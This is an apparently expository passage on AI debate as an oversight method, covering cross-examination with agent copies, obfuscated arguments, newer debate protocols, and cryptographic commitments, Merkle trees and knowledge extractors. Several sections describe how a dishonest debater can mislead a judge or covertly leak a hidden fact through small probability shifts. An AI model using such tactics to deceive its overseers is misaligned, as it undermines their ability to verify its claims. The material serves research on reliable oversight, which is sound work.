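These results allow debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to run in polynomial time, even against an opponent with no such limit. The debates are about a computation that takes *T* steps and uses *S* bits of memory. Some steps may ask for a human judgement, and *l* is the length of such a query.

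Without cross-examination, the debaters keep halving the computation, as they did when counting primes. At each midpoint, Alice states the full contents of memory. For a million steps, about twenty rounds leave a single step to check, but the judge also has to read every memory state Alice described.

In cross-examination, Alice writes out a record of the entire computation. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and repeats the step. If Alice's answer is correct, an accurate record will pass the check whichever step Bob names. If her answer is wrong, her record must contain a step that does not follow from the ones before it, and Bob can find that step by running the computation himself.

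The table compares the two methods for a million steps, 10,000 bits of memory and 100-bit queries. It omits constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms.

| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice provides | The whole memory at about 20 points | A record of every step |
| Judge's time, general formula | *S* log *T* | *l* log *T* |
| Judge's time in this example | About 200,000 | About 2,000 |
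| Honest debater's time in this example | About 20 million | About 20 million |

The judge's work falls by a factor of 100 because it now depends on the length of a query instead of the size of the memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also compare their method with the best single-prover protocol known at the time. The verifier's work in that protocol grows with the square of the memory size, which here is 100 million before further factors, and the protocol fails when the computation calls a black box.

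In both debates, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. If the computation is a review of a long legal contract, a person might have to judge only one disputed passage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination more broadly than the 2019 rules. Under their definition, the debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the judge can read selected parts of the transcript. Selective reading is enough for the debate about a million steps. Alice cannot edit her record after Bob points to a step, so the record commits her as firmly as a snapshot would. Copies are necessary when the record is too long to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use copies to produce random numbers in a version of the protocol for uncertain human judgements.

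*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), counts how many bits the judge has to read. The computation is a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate, one for its value and two for its inputs, or 23 in total.

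The same trick works on the judge's own task. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. The judge then needs to read only O(log *n*) bits for any problem that debate can decide in PSPACE, where *n* is the length of the input, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of bits. For an input of a million bits, the estimated total is around 20.

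The judge could not manage with far fewer bits. Each bit the judge reads can send the next look-up to one of two positions, so a judge who reads 20 bits can reach only about a million positions. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes about 20 bits. The same limit keeps this method within PSPACE (strictly, PSPACE with a hint that depends only on the input's length), because locating one entry in an exponentially long table takes a much longer pointer. This paper also returns to debaters with unlimited computing power, and its version of cross-examination uses no copies.

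### One question per copy

The ideal guarantee assumes that each copy receives a single question. A copy that receives ten questions together can base each answer on all ten. The agent still behaves as a fixed table, but the table has one entry for every possible set of ten questions, and two entries need not agree about a question they share. Kiwi and colleagues call a prover "functional" if it answers each question in a set as though it were the only one, and part of their proof deals with provers that aren't functional.

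Two players who cannot communicate can sometimes do better if they see several questions at once. Suppose Ann and Ben each receive a random bit, and to win, both must name the same player and state the bit that player received. One of them always has to guess, so they win half the time. If they played two such games independently, they would win both a quarter of the time. If they see both games' bits before answering, they can agree to name Ann in the first game and Ben in the second. Ben guesses that Ann's first bit equals his second bit, and Ann guesses that Ben's second bit equals her first. They then win both games whenever those two bits match, which is half the time.

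Fortnow and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier version of their paper. They assumed that parallel interrogations would be independent as long as the provers could not communicate. They later found that this was false and withdrew two results that relied on it.

The 2019 rules let a debater ask follow-up questions of the copy that gave an earlier answer, and that copy remembers the earlier exchange. Its reply is still fixed in advance, but it depends on the whole conversation, so the copy can fit its second answer to its first, as the host in Evil Hangman does. An overseer who wants to test whether two answers agree should put each question to a different fresh copy.

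A reworded question also has its own entry in the table. A deterministic agent may always answer yes to "Does the iceberg include the air bubble?" and no to "Are you counting the trapped air as part of the iceberg?" The overseer therefore learns nothing new by repeating a question word for word, but rephrasing it can reveal that the agent has no settled meaning in mind.

The wording of a question can also reveal what happened after the snapshot. If Bob asks, "Since you say the water spills over, does the iceberg include the air?", the copy can infer that he is about to attack the spill. The answer is still in the table, but the agent can have a different answer ready for each line of attack. Neutral wording prevents this. The formal protocols do the same by choosing questions so that no prover can tell from its own question what the verifier asked elsewhere.

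### Settled answers can be false

An agent that has committed to a false story can tell it consistently to everyone who questions one of its copies, so someone still has to find the error. In the debate about a million-step computation, Bob has to repeat the whole computation to find it. If a single step were wrong, a judge working alone who checked 2,000 random steps would have only a 0.2% chance of finding it.

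Random checks work much better when a few errors cannot change the result. Chen and colleagues use this to avoid needing an opponent, because they doubt that real debates will have two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change. If errors in fewer than 1% of the judgements cannot change the output, a false output requires errors in at least 1% of them, and 500 random checks will miss all of those errors less than 1% of the time.

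Chen and colleagues found that the prover still has to commit. When later questions depend on earlier answers, many slightly different sets of answers can pass the checks, and a prover could switch between them. To prevent this, they have the prover start by sending checksums, which are short values computed from its answers. Their method does not extend to every computation. Other researchers had already shown that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check computations whose result depends on every answer from the black box being right.

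An agent can also have effects that the verdict does not measure, such as leaking information. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied the version of the 2023 protocol in which Alice reports a probability at every step and the judge tolerates small errors. Alice can shift each probability slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the debate. These shifts barely affect her chance of winning, but they reveal information about the fact, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest that the opponent also look for shifts that persist across many rounds, which limits the leak but does not stop it. A snapshot would not stop it either, because an agent can decide on the shifted answers in advance.

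### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but the dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number.

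Cross-examination doesn't help here, because copies of the dishonest debater will say there is no factor in whatever range the opponent asks about. Their answers never conflict, and nearly all of them are true.

A dishonest debater can build such arguments for any false claim F. It picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it cannot imply something false, and if A is false, the first assertion is false. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions. One is false, and the debater doesn't know which.

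The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint, saying that the honest argument has a flaw somewhere that is too hard to find. The judge then sees two long arguments in which every step checked so far looks sound. Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to defeat debate, because the honest side could explain why factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by the physics puzzles, since they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied. Honest arguments were long too. Two that they mapped out had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win.

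This removes most of what cross-examination gains in theory. The proof for NEXP assumes that Bob can find any error, however deep it is. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only claims in MA, the class of claims with a short proof that a judge can check quickly using random choices. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol works within this limit. Alice has to write out her full argument, which keeps it short enough for Bob to check every step.

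Two newer protocols try to handle longer arguments without asking Bob to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the game that Guan and Hou used to train their agents. Bob first estimates how likely each part of Alice's claim is to be true. Alice then picks a part, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and earns more the further off it was. Suppose one of ten parts is false and nobody knows which, so Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will probably be off by only one percentage point.

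Bob can make estimates that Alice could improve on only by using much more computing power than she does, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it allows mistakes on individual ones. In the last round, the protocol runs Alice again with none of the debate in her context, much as cross-examination does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026.

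In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave a guarantee for each question. Alice again splits her claim into parts and marks each one true or false. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

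They measure sensitivity with a number, ρ. For Alice's claim that 200 papers out of 300 support her, ρ is 4, which matches Bob's one in four chance of picking a false mark. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one error would overturn her majority, so ρ is 50 and Bob can object. When an argument has *d* levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of catching a false claim. With five levels and ρ equal to 4, this is one in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching it. Splitting every claim into 99 parts over five levels would produce more than nine billion final claims to check.

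Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. However, both new protocols reject some correct arguments. A long mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so it is as sensitive as the false argument about RSA-2048. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument as computer-checkable proofs and use debate for the rest.

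## Commitment schemes compared with snapshots

An overseer can only snapshot something it can copy. Cryptographers mostly deal with people, companies and remote computers that they can't copy, so they developed commitment schemes as another way to stop a party from changing its answers.

A *commitment scheme* is a protocol with two phases. In the commit phase, the committer chooses a value and sends the receiver data that depends on it. In the reveal phase, the committer opens the commitment by disclosing the value and whatever the receiver needs to check it against the earlier data. The scheme is *binding* if the committer cannot open one commitment to two different values, and *hiding* if the receiver learns nothing about the value before the reveal phase.

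*Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crepeau, 1988) describes a commitment scheme that needs no mathematics. Peggy writes a 0 or a 1 on the floor and covers it with opaque tape before Vic looks. She can't change the digit after that, and he can't read it until she lets him peel the tape off.

### Sealing a word with a hash

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long, and always gives the same output for the same input. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share an output, which is called a collision. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision in practice.

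Suppose the host in Hangman picks *rat* and sends the guesser the hash of that word. The host can't later claim to have picked *cat*, because *cat* has a different hash. But the guesser knows there are only six possible words, so she can hash all six and see which one matches. The commitment is binding but not hiding. The same attack works on any value from a short list, such as yes or no.

To prevent this, the host picks a random 256-bit value, puts it in front of the word and hashes the result. At the end of the game, the host reveals both the word and the value. The guesser recomputes the hash and checks every answer against the word. She can't test her six candidates during the game, because she would have to combine each one with about 10<sup>77</sup> possible random values.

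The random value needs a fixed length. Otherwise, in a game that allowed both *rat* and *at*, the host could move the *r* from the start of the word to the end of the random value. The hashed string would be the same, so the host could open the commitment as either word.

Collision resistance makes this scheme binding but doesn't guarantee that it is hiding. For example, appending the last letter of the input to a collision-resistant function's output would make collisions no easier to find, but every commitment would reveal that letter. Cryptographers therefore also assume that the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the random value.

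*On the Security of Succinct Interactive Arguments from Vector Commitments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard estimate of how hard collisions are to find. For an ideal hash function with λ-bit outputs, an attacker who makes *t* attempts finds a collision with probability at most about *t*<sup>2</sup>/2<sup>λ</sup>. With 256-bit outputs and a billion billion attempts, the chance is less than one in 10<sup>40</sup>.

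### Why no scheme is perfect on both sides

If both parties have unlimited computing power, a commitment scheme cannot be both hiding and binding. If the data that the receiver holds after the commit phase has a valid opening for only one value, the receiver can try every possible opening until one works, and so learn the value. If it has valid openings for two values, the committer can find both and choose between them later.

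Brassard and colleagues call this an "apparent contradiction" and resolve it by assuming that one party has limited computing power. One of their schemes hides the value perfectly. The parties agree on a prime *p* and a number α whose powers give every remainder from 1 to *p* − 1 when divided by *p*. The receiver picks a number *s* in that range. To commit to a bit *b*, the committer picks a random *y* and sends the remainder when *s*<sup>b</sup>α<sup>y</sup> is divided by *p*.

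With *p* = 11, α = 2 and *s* = 7, the committer can commit to 0 using *y* = 3 by sending 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. But 8 is also a commitment to 1 using *y* = 6, because 7 × 2<sup>6</sup> = 448, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11. Each number from 1 to 10 can be opened as 0 with one value of *y* and as 1 with another, so the number tells the receiver nothing about which bit was chosen, however much computing power the receiver has. The committer could cheat by working out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 7. This is easy when *p* is 11, but nobody knows a practical method for a well-chosen prime with several hundred digits.

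Other schemes bind the committer perfectly. For example, the committer can send an encrypted bit that has only one possible decryption. No amount of computing power would let the committer reveal it as the other bit, but a receiver with enough computing power could decrypt it.

The choice between unconditional binding and unconditional hiding depends partly on timing. A committer who wants to open a commitment two ways has to break the scheme's computational assumption before the protocol ends, but a receiver who wants to read an encrypted commitment can store it and wait years for a better algorithm. Debate needs binding more than hiding, so it can tolerate an assumption that fails a few years later. A hash commitment is suitable because collisions only have to be infeasible to find until the debater opens it.

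### Commitments from two provers who cannot talk

Separating two provers can replace the limit on computing power. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, compare the verifier to an interrogator who checks the alibi of two suspects in separate rooms. In their scheme, one prover makes the commitment and the other opens it:

1. Before the verifier separates them, the provers agree on a random number *r*, which is 0, 1 or 2.
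2. The verifier tosses a coin and tells only the first prover the result. To commit to a bit *m*, the first prover replies with *m* + *r* after heads or *m* − *r* after tails, in each case giving the remainder after division by 3.
3. To open the commitment, the second prover states *r*, and the verifier works out *m*.

Since *r* is random, the reply is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whichever bit the first prover chose, so it tells the verifier nothing about the bit. To open the commitment to the wrong bit, the second prover has to misstate *r* by one, but the right direction depends on the coin, which it hasn't seen. A wrong guess makes *m* come out as 2, which isn't a bit, so the verifier catches half of all attempts. If the provers have to commit to the same bit twenty times, their chance of changing it undetected is less than one in a million.

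This works even against provers with unlimited computing power, as long as they can't communicate. An overseer that questions separate copies of an agent also depends on the copies being unable to communicate.

### One hash for a million entries

In the debate about a million-step computation, Alice wrote out a record of every step. She could instead commit to the record with a single hash, using a structure called a Merkle tree:

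1. She hashes each entry in the record, adding blank entries to bring the total to 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576.
2. She joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
3. She repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. This takes twenty rounds.

Alice sends the judge the 32-byte root. She computes about two million hashes in total, which takes a laptop a few seconds at most.

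Suppose the tree has four entries, with hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>. To open the second entry, Alice sends the judge that entry, along with *h*<sub>1</sub> and the combined hash of *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>. The judge hashes the entry to get *h*<sub>2</sub>, hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> together, then hashes the result with the combined hash that Alice sent. If this gives the root, the judge accepts the entry. Alice sends one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, so opening one entry in a tree of a million takes twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

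If Alice could open the same position to two different entries, the judge's two calculations would start from different inputs and end at the same root. At some level of the tree, two different inputs must then have produced the same hash, so Alice would have found a collision. The root therefore fixes every entry, including those she never opens. Chiesa and colleagues call this property position binding. Kilian's protocol relies on it so that a prover can commit to a very long proof and open only the entries the verifier picks.

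A Merkle tree does not automatically keep its entries secret. If an entry is a yes or a no, the judge can identify it from its hash, just as the guesser identified *rat*. Alice can prevent this by adding a random value to each entry.

If the tree has no random values, Bob can also use it to find Alice's mistake without reading her record. He runs the computation himself and builds his own tree. If his root differs from hers, he asks for the two hashes just below her root. He moves to the left half if the left hashes differ, and otherwise to the right, then repeats the comparison at the next level. After twenty comparisons, he reaches the first entry on which they disagree. All the earlier entries match his, so Alice must have gone wrong at this step. The method works only if two honest debaters would produce identical entries, which rules out arguments in ordinary prose.

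### The two tools side by side

The costs in the table are for the million-entry tree.

| | Commitment scheme | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | A value that the agent has already written down | The agent's response to any question, including questions nobody has thought of yet |
| Who must cooperate | The agent, once to commit and again to open | Whoever runs the agent; the agent need not know |
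| What the overseer must trust | A hardness assumption, such as that nobody can find a collision | That the copy is complete, unaltered and isolated |
| What stays secret | Everything the agent has not opened | Only what the copies decline to reveal and nobody can read from the saved state |
| What it costs | About two million hashes, then 640 bytes for each opened entry | Storage for the saved state, and a run of the agent for each question |
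| What proves a breach | Two valid openings of one commitment | Contradictory answers, with evidence that both came from the snapshot |

The first row shows why debate needed snapshots. With a Merkle tree, debaters could have committed to Barnes's list of claims by sending only 32 bytes, but they would still have had to write the whole list before hashing it.

Commitment schemes need more cooperation from the agent than snapshots do. The agent can refuse to open its commitment, although a refusal is easier to recognise than a copy's evasive answer, and the rules can count it as a loss. The agent also has to keep its random value until the reveal phase. The language models that forgot their Hangman word between turns would have lost the random value too, so the system running them would have to store both the word and the value.

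Snapshots can take little storage for a language model that only talks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the overseer needs to save only the conversation, because it can run the same model again with the later messages removed from its context. Each question still requires a new run of the model, whereas checking an opened entry takes 21 hashes.

The two methods also differ in whom they protect. The receiver of a commitment can't forge an opening, so the committer is safe from false accusations. An overseer with a snapshot could invent an answer and attribute it to a copy of the agent, and the agent couldn't prove otherwise. Even genuine answers may need interpretation. If one copy says it was thinking of a dog and another says a canine, a judge has to decide whether they disagree. Two valid openings of one commitment need no such judgement, and anyone can check them with a short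 program.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

Suppose Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities, and want to toss a coin over the telephone to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice tosses the coin, she can tell him he lost whatever the result. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) solves this problem with a commitment. In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number *x* and sends Bob *f*(*x*), where *f* is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bob guesses whether *x* is even or odd. Alice then reveals *x*, and Bob checks that *f*(*x*) matches the value she sent.

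A function can be hard to reverse and still reveal whether its input is even, so Blum's full protocol uses squares. Bob multiplies two large primes to get a number *n*. Alice picks *x* and sends the remainder of *x*<sup>2</sup> after division by *n*. Several numbers have squares that leave this same remainder. Half of them are of one type and half are of another, and anyone who knows which number Alice picked can easily tell its type. Bob guesses the type of *x*.

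For *n* = 77, the squares of 2 and 9 both leave a remainder of 4, and the two numbers are of different types. Bob sees only the 4, so he has to guess which type Alice chose. Alice could cheat if she knew a number of each type, but then she could also factor *n*. The largest number that divides both *n* and the difference between her two numbers is a factor of *n*. In this example, the difference is 9 − 2 = 7, which divides 77. The commitment therefore hides her choice perfectly, and it binds her as long as she can't factor *n*.

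Blum used 160-digit numbers and assumed that a thousand of the fastest computers of the time could not factor them in five years. Factoring a number later cannot change a finished coin toss, but someone who learns the factors can mislead a court about what happened, so Blum proposed a five-year limit on lawsuits. Mathematicians factored a number of that size in 2003.

Alice learns the result before Bob does, so she might hang up if she has lost. Blum has both parties sign their messages so that a judge can make her finish. Cryptographers have since proved that without such a judge, no exchange of messages between two parties can completely remove the advantage of being able to quit after learning the result first.

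Debaters face a similar problem in the 2023 protocol for uncertain human judgements. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a review of research on caffeine and learning, Alice says there is a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in a particular study. The debate needs a definite answer to continue, so the protocol draws a random number between 0 and 1, which neither debater should be able to control, and records a flaw if the number is at most 0.75.

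The protocol adds a number from each side and drops any whole part, so 0.40 and 0.85 give 0.25. If one number is random and the other side chose its number without seeing the random one, the result is random too. But if Bob hears Alice say 0.40 and wants the study to count as sound, he can answer 0.50 to bring the total to 0.90, which is above the threshold.

A commitment would prevent this. Alice would hash 0.40 with a random value and send Bob the hash. After Bob stated his number, Alice would reveal hers and the random value, and Bob would check them against the hash. The hash hides Alice's number until Bob has answered and keeps her from changing it afterwards.

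Brown-Cohen and colleagues use copies instead. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a number, and Bob asks a copy of Alice. Neither copy has seen the other's number, so neither can adjust its own in response. There is no commitment to open, so a debater who dislikes the result can't withhold it by refusing to open one.

In practice, someone trustworthy has to run the copies. Otherwise, Alice could keep asking Bob's copy until it gave a number that suited her. The copies also need a source of randomness, because a deterministic copy would give the same number every time. A judge who can run copies fairly could draw the number instead. The divorced couple had nobody to do this. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer-checked version of their proof, they took the random numbers from an outside source.

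### When an overseer could use both

If an overseer runs a debate on its own system, it can save each statement as the debater makes it, so a hash adds little. Hashes are more useful when the debaters run on computers the overseer does not control. Suppose two companies enter their models in a debate where both sides must write their opening arguments at the same time. Neither company is likely to hand over a copy of its model. But each can send a hash of its argument, made with a random value, and send the argument itself only after both hashes have arrived, so neither side can adapt its opening to the other's.

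Commitment schemes and snapshots work together when an argument is too long for the judge to read, or contains material such as patients' records that the debater should disclose only where necessary. Alice first commits to the full text with a Merkle tree, then reveals the passages that come into dispute. The commitment prevents her from changing her words, but it doesn't establish what she meant by them. For example, if she committed to "the iceberg's displacement increases", the overseer still needs a snapshot to ask her whether "the iceberg" includes the air bubble.

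The overseer should take the snapshot after Alice has committed to the text. If it took the snapshot earlier, each copy might write a different argument, and its answers would be weak evidence about the one she hashed. A copy made from the later snapshot has the text in its context, so the overseer can compare its answers with the passages Alice opens. If Alice changes her story, she will contradict either her copies or the committed text, which she can no longer edit.

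An overseer can also commit to the snapshot by publishing a hash of the file that holds the agent's saved state before anyone asks a question. An outside auditor who later receives the file can check that nobody has changed it and then ask the questions again. If the agent is deterministic, the hash fixes the whole table of answers that was too long to write out. The hash does not prove that the file is complete, or that it contains the agent that took part in the debate.

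Combining commitment schemes with snapshots makes it harder for Alice to keep secrets from the overseer. A copy of Alice taken after the commitment has the full text and the random values, and the overseer can ask it to disclose them. Even if the copy refuses, it has to open whichever entries the protocol requires. The overseer can ask for one entry, rewind the copy, ask for another, and repeat this until the overseer has seen the whole text.

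## How cryptographers extract knowledge by rewinding a prover

Rewinding Alice until she has opened every entry of a committed text is a standard technique in cryptographic proofs. Cryptographers call an algorithm that does this an *extractor*. It runs the prover several times from a saved state to recover what the prover must know. Cryptographers also use extractors to define what it means for a machine to know something.

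### A definition of knowledge

A website can check that a user knows a password by asking for it, but then the website learns the password. A *proof of knowledge* is a protocol that convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret, and many of these protocols keep the secret hidden. "Knows" is hard to define here, because the prover may be a program and the verifier sees only its messages.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff suggested a way to define what it means for a prover to know a secret, and *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) made the definition precise. A prover knows a secret if an efficient algorithm, called an extractor, could compute the secret by using the prover as a subroutine. The extractor can send the prover any messages, read the replies, rewind the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and send something else.

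The definition allows the extractor more time when the prover is less convincing. Let *p* be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier, and let κ, the knowledge error, be the probability that a prover could do so without knowing the secret. If *p* is greater than κ, the extractor must find the secret in at most *n*<sup>c</sup>/(*p* − κ) steps on average, where *n* is the length of the public input and *c* is a fixed number. Earlier definitions required nothing of the extractor when the prover seldom succeeded.

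Bellare and Goldreich illustrate knowledge error with two networks that are identical except for the labels on their nodes. The prover claims to know how the labels match. It sends a freshly relabelled copy of the first network, the verifier picks one of the originals, and the prover must show how the copy's labels match that original's. A prover that doesn't know how the two originals match can guess which one the verifier will pick and build the copy from it, so it passes half the time, and the knowledge error κ is 1/2. But a prover that can match the same copy to both originals must know how they match each other, because it can go from the first network to the copy and then to the second.

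The extractor may take up to 10 × *n*<sup>c</sup> steps if a prover passes this test 60% of the time, and up to 100 × *n*<sup>c</sup> if the prover passes 51% of the time. Repeating the test twenty times in a row reduces the knowledge error to about one in a million.

### Two answers to one first message

*Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) adapted an earlier protocol so that a smart card could prove its identity. The card holds a secret exponent, and the verifier knows a public number computed from it. The example below uses tiny numbers and omits a minus sign in Schnorr's version that doesn't affect the argument.

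The protocol works with remainders after division by a prime, here 23. Because 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, and adding 11 to an exponent doesn't change the remainder. The card's secret is the exponent 7, and its public number is 13, the remainder of 2<sup>7</sup> = 128. With a prime this small, anyone could find the 7 by trying a few exponents. Schnorr suggested a prime of at least 512 bits, for which the methods known in 1991 needed at least 2<sup>72</sup> steps.

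1. The card picks a random number *r*, here 5, and sends the remainder of 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which is 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge.
3. The card multiplies the challenge by its secret, adds *r* and sends the remainder after division by 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2 raised to the answer leaves the same remainder as 9 times 13 raised to the challenge.

An extractor saves the card's state after step 1, sends one challenge, then rewinds the card and sends another.

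| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 9 | 9 |
| Challenge | 3 | 8 |
| Card's calculation | 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 | 5 + 8 × 7 = 61 |
| Answer | 4 | 6 |
| Both sides of the verifier's check | 16 | 18 |

The extractor doesn't have *r* or the secret *x*, but it has the remainders that *r* + 3*x* and *r* + 8*x* leave when divided by 11, which are 4 and 6. Subtracting the first sum from the second removes *r* and shows that 5*x* leaves a remainder of 2. Only *x* = 7 fits, since 5 × 7 = 35. As a formula, *x* = (4 − 6)/(3 − 8) = 7 modulo 11. The extractor can confirm this by checking that 2<sup>7</sup> gives the public number.

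One correct answer would have proved much less. Someone who doesn't know the secret can guess that the challenge will be 3, choose 4 as the answer and work backwards to a first message, 9, that makes the check succeed. The cheat has no answer ready for any other challenge, so this works one time in eleven here, and once in 2<sup>72</sup> attempts with the 72-bit challenges Schnorr proposed for signatures.

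The extractor must also save the state after the card has picked its random number, because the two answers determine the secret only if they share a first message. If the extractor restarted the card from the beginning, the card would pick a new random number. If the new number were *r* = 2, the card would answer the challenge 8 with 3, and the same formula would give (4 − 3)/(3 − 8) = 2, which is wrong.

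For the same reason, an honest card must never answer two challenges with the same *r*. *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a draft specification for protocols of this type, says the prover keeps a "single-use private state" between its first message and its answer.

Schnorr's protocol has *special soundness*, which means that anyone with two accepted answers to different challenges after the same first message can efficiently compute the secret. If computing the secret takes *k* such answers, cryptographers call the protocol *k*-special sound.

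The extractor has to get two accepted answers from a prover that may fail most of the time. Schnorr's procedure runs the prover with new random choices and a random challenge each time until the prover succeeds. If this takes *u* runs, the procedure keeps the random choices from the successful run and tries up to 4*u* new challenges. If none of them produces a second usable answer, the procedure starts again.

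A grid shows why this works. It has a row for each set of random choices the prover could make, a column for each challenge, and a mark wherever the prover succeeds. If the prover succeeds 1% of the time, 1% of the squares are marked, and rows with fewer than 0.5% of their squares marked hold at most half of all the marks. The first success therefore has at least an even chance of being in one of the other rows, where a new challenge has at least a 0.5% chance of succeeding. Schnorr calculated that each pass through the procedure works more than 7% of the time, so the total number of runs is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the prover's success rate. The procedure requires only that the prover succeed more than twice as often as it would by guessing the challenge.

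### The forking lemma

Schnorr turned the protocol into a signature scheme by replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash of the first message and the text to be signed. A forger can hash thousands of first messages and choose which one to build its signature on, so it isn't obvious when an extractor should supply a new challenge.

Proofs about such schemes usually model the hash function as an oracle whose entries are random, and let the extractor fill in each entry when the forger looks it up. Pointcheval and Stern (2000), in *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures*, use this to get two answers:

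1. The extractor runs the forger until it produces a valid signature, and notes which look-up supplied the challenge.
2. It rewinds the forger to just before that look-up and fills in new random values from there on.
3. It repeats the second step until the forger produces another signature based on the same look-up.

The two signatures have the same first message but different challenges, so they reveal the secret key. This result is called the *forking lemma* because the runs are identical up to one look-up and then differ.

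Jutla, in *An Abstract Multi-Forking Lemma*, restates a general form of it by Bellare and Neven:

frk ≥ acc × (acc/*q* − 1/*h*)

Here acc is the probability that one run succeeds, *q* is the number of look-ups, *h* is the number of possible hash values, and frk is the probability that one run followed by one rerun gives a usable pair. If the forger succeeds one time in ten and makes 1,000 look-ups, and *h* is large enough that 1/*h* is negligible, the chance of a usable pair is at least one in 100,000.

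Most of this loss arises because both runs must succeed and must base the signature on the same look-up. Two independent runs would both succeed with probability acc<sup>2</sup>, or one in a hundred. A run and its rerun are at least this likely to both succeed, because a run that succeeded probably had a promising start, which the rerun shares. Requiring the same look-up divides the probability by another factor of *q* in the worst case. The term 1/*h* accounts for the chance that the new challenge equals the old one.

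Rewinding a forger who succeeds with probability acc yields the secret with probability of about acc<sup>2</sup>. This squaring weakens a security proof even when there is only one challenge. In an example from *A High-Moment Forking Lemma for Σ-Protocols*, nobody can find the secret with a probability above about 2<sup>−96</sup>, but the proof guarantees only that a forger's success rate is at most about 2<sup>−48</sup>.

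An extractor that can try repeatedly does better by saving its first successful run and repeating only the part after the fork. Pointcheval and Stern use up to 2/acc runs to get a first signature and up to 14*q*/acc reruns to get a second. The whole procedure succeeds at least one time in nine. For the forger above, the limits are 20 runs and 140,000 reruns. Some protocols need more than two answers. By Jutla's formula, once the first run has succeeded, collecting ten more answers from the same fork would take about 300,000 reruns and have at least a 37% chance of success.

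A forger can evaluate a hash function on its own computer as often as it likes, so *On the Exact Security of Schnorr-Type Signatures* (2012) gives 2<sup>60</sup> as a possible number of look-ups. The extractor might then take around 2<sup>60</sup> times as long as the forger. If finding the secret takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps, the proof would rule out only forgers that need fewer than about 2<sup>68</sup> steps.

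### Rebuilding a long proof from fragments

The secret in Schnorr's protocol is a single number, so two short answers are enough to recover it. In Kilian's 1992 protocol, the proof is far longer than anything the prover sends. The prover writes it as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a format that lets a verifier detect errors by reading a few randomly chosen entries.

1. The prover commits to the PCP with a Merkle tree and sends the root.
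2. The verifier sends random bits, which determine the entries it will check.
3. The prover opens those entries.
4. The verifier accepts if the openings match the root and the entries pass the PCP's test.

With a million entries and twenty checks, the hashes for the openings take up about 13 kilobytes.

The PCP's guarantee applies to a fixed string. If the claim is false, every string fails the test with high probability. But a cheating prover sends only a root and a few entries, and might never have written a complete string. So a proof of security has to show that the prover's answers come from one string, by rebuilding that string.

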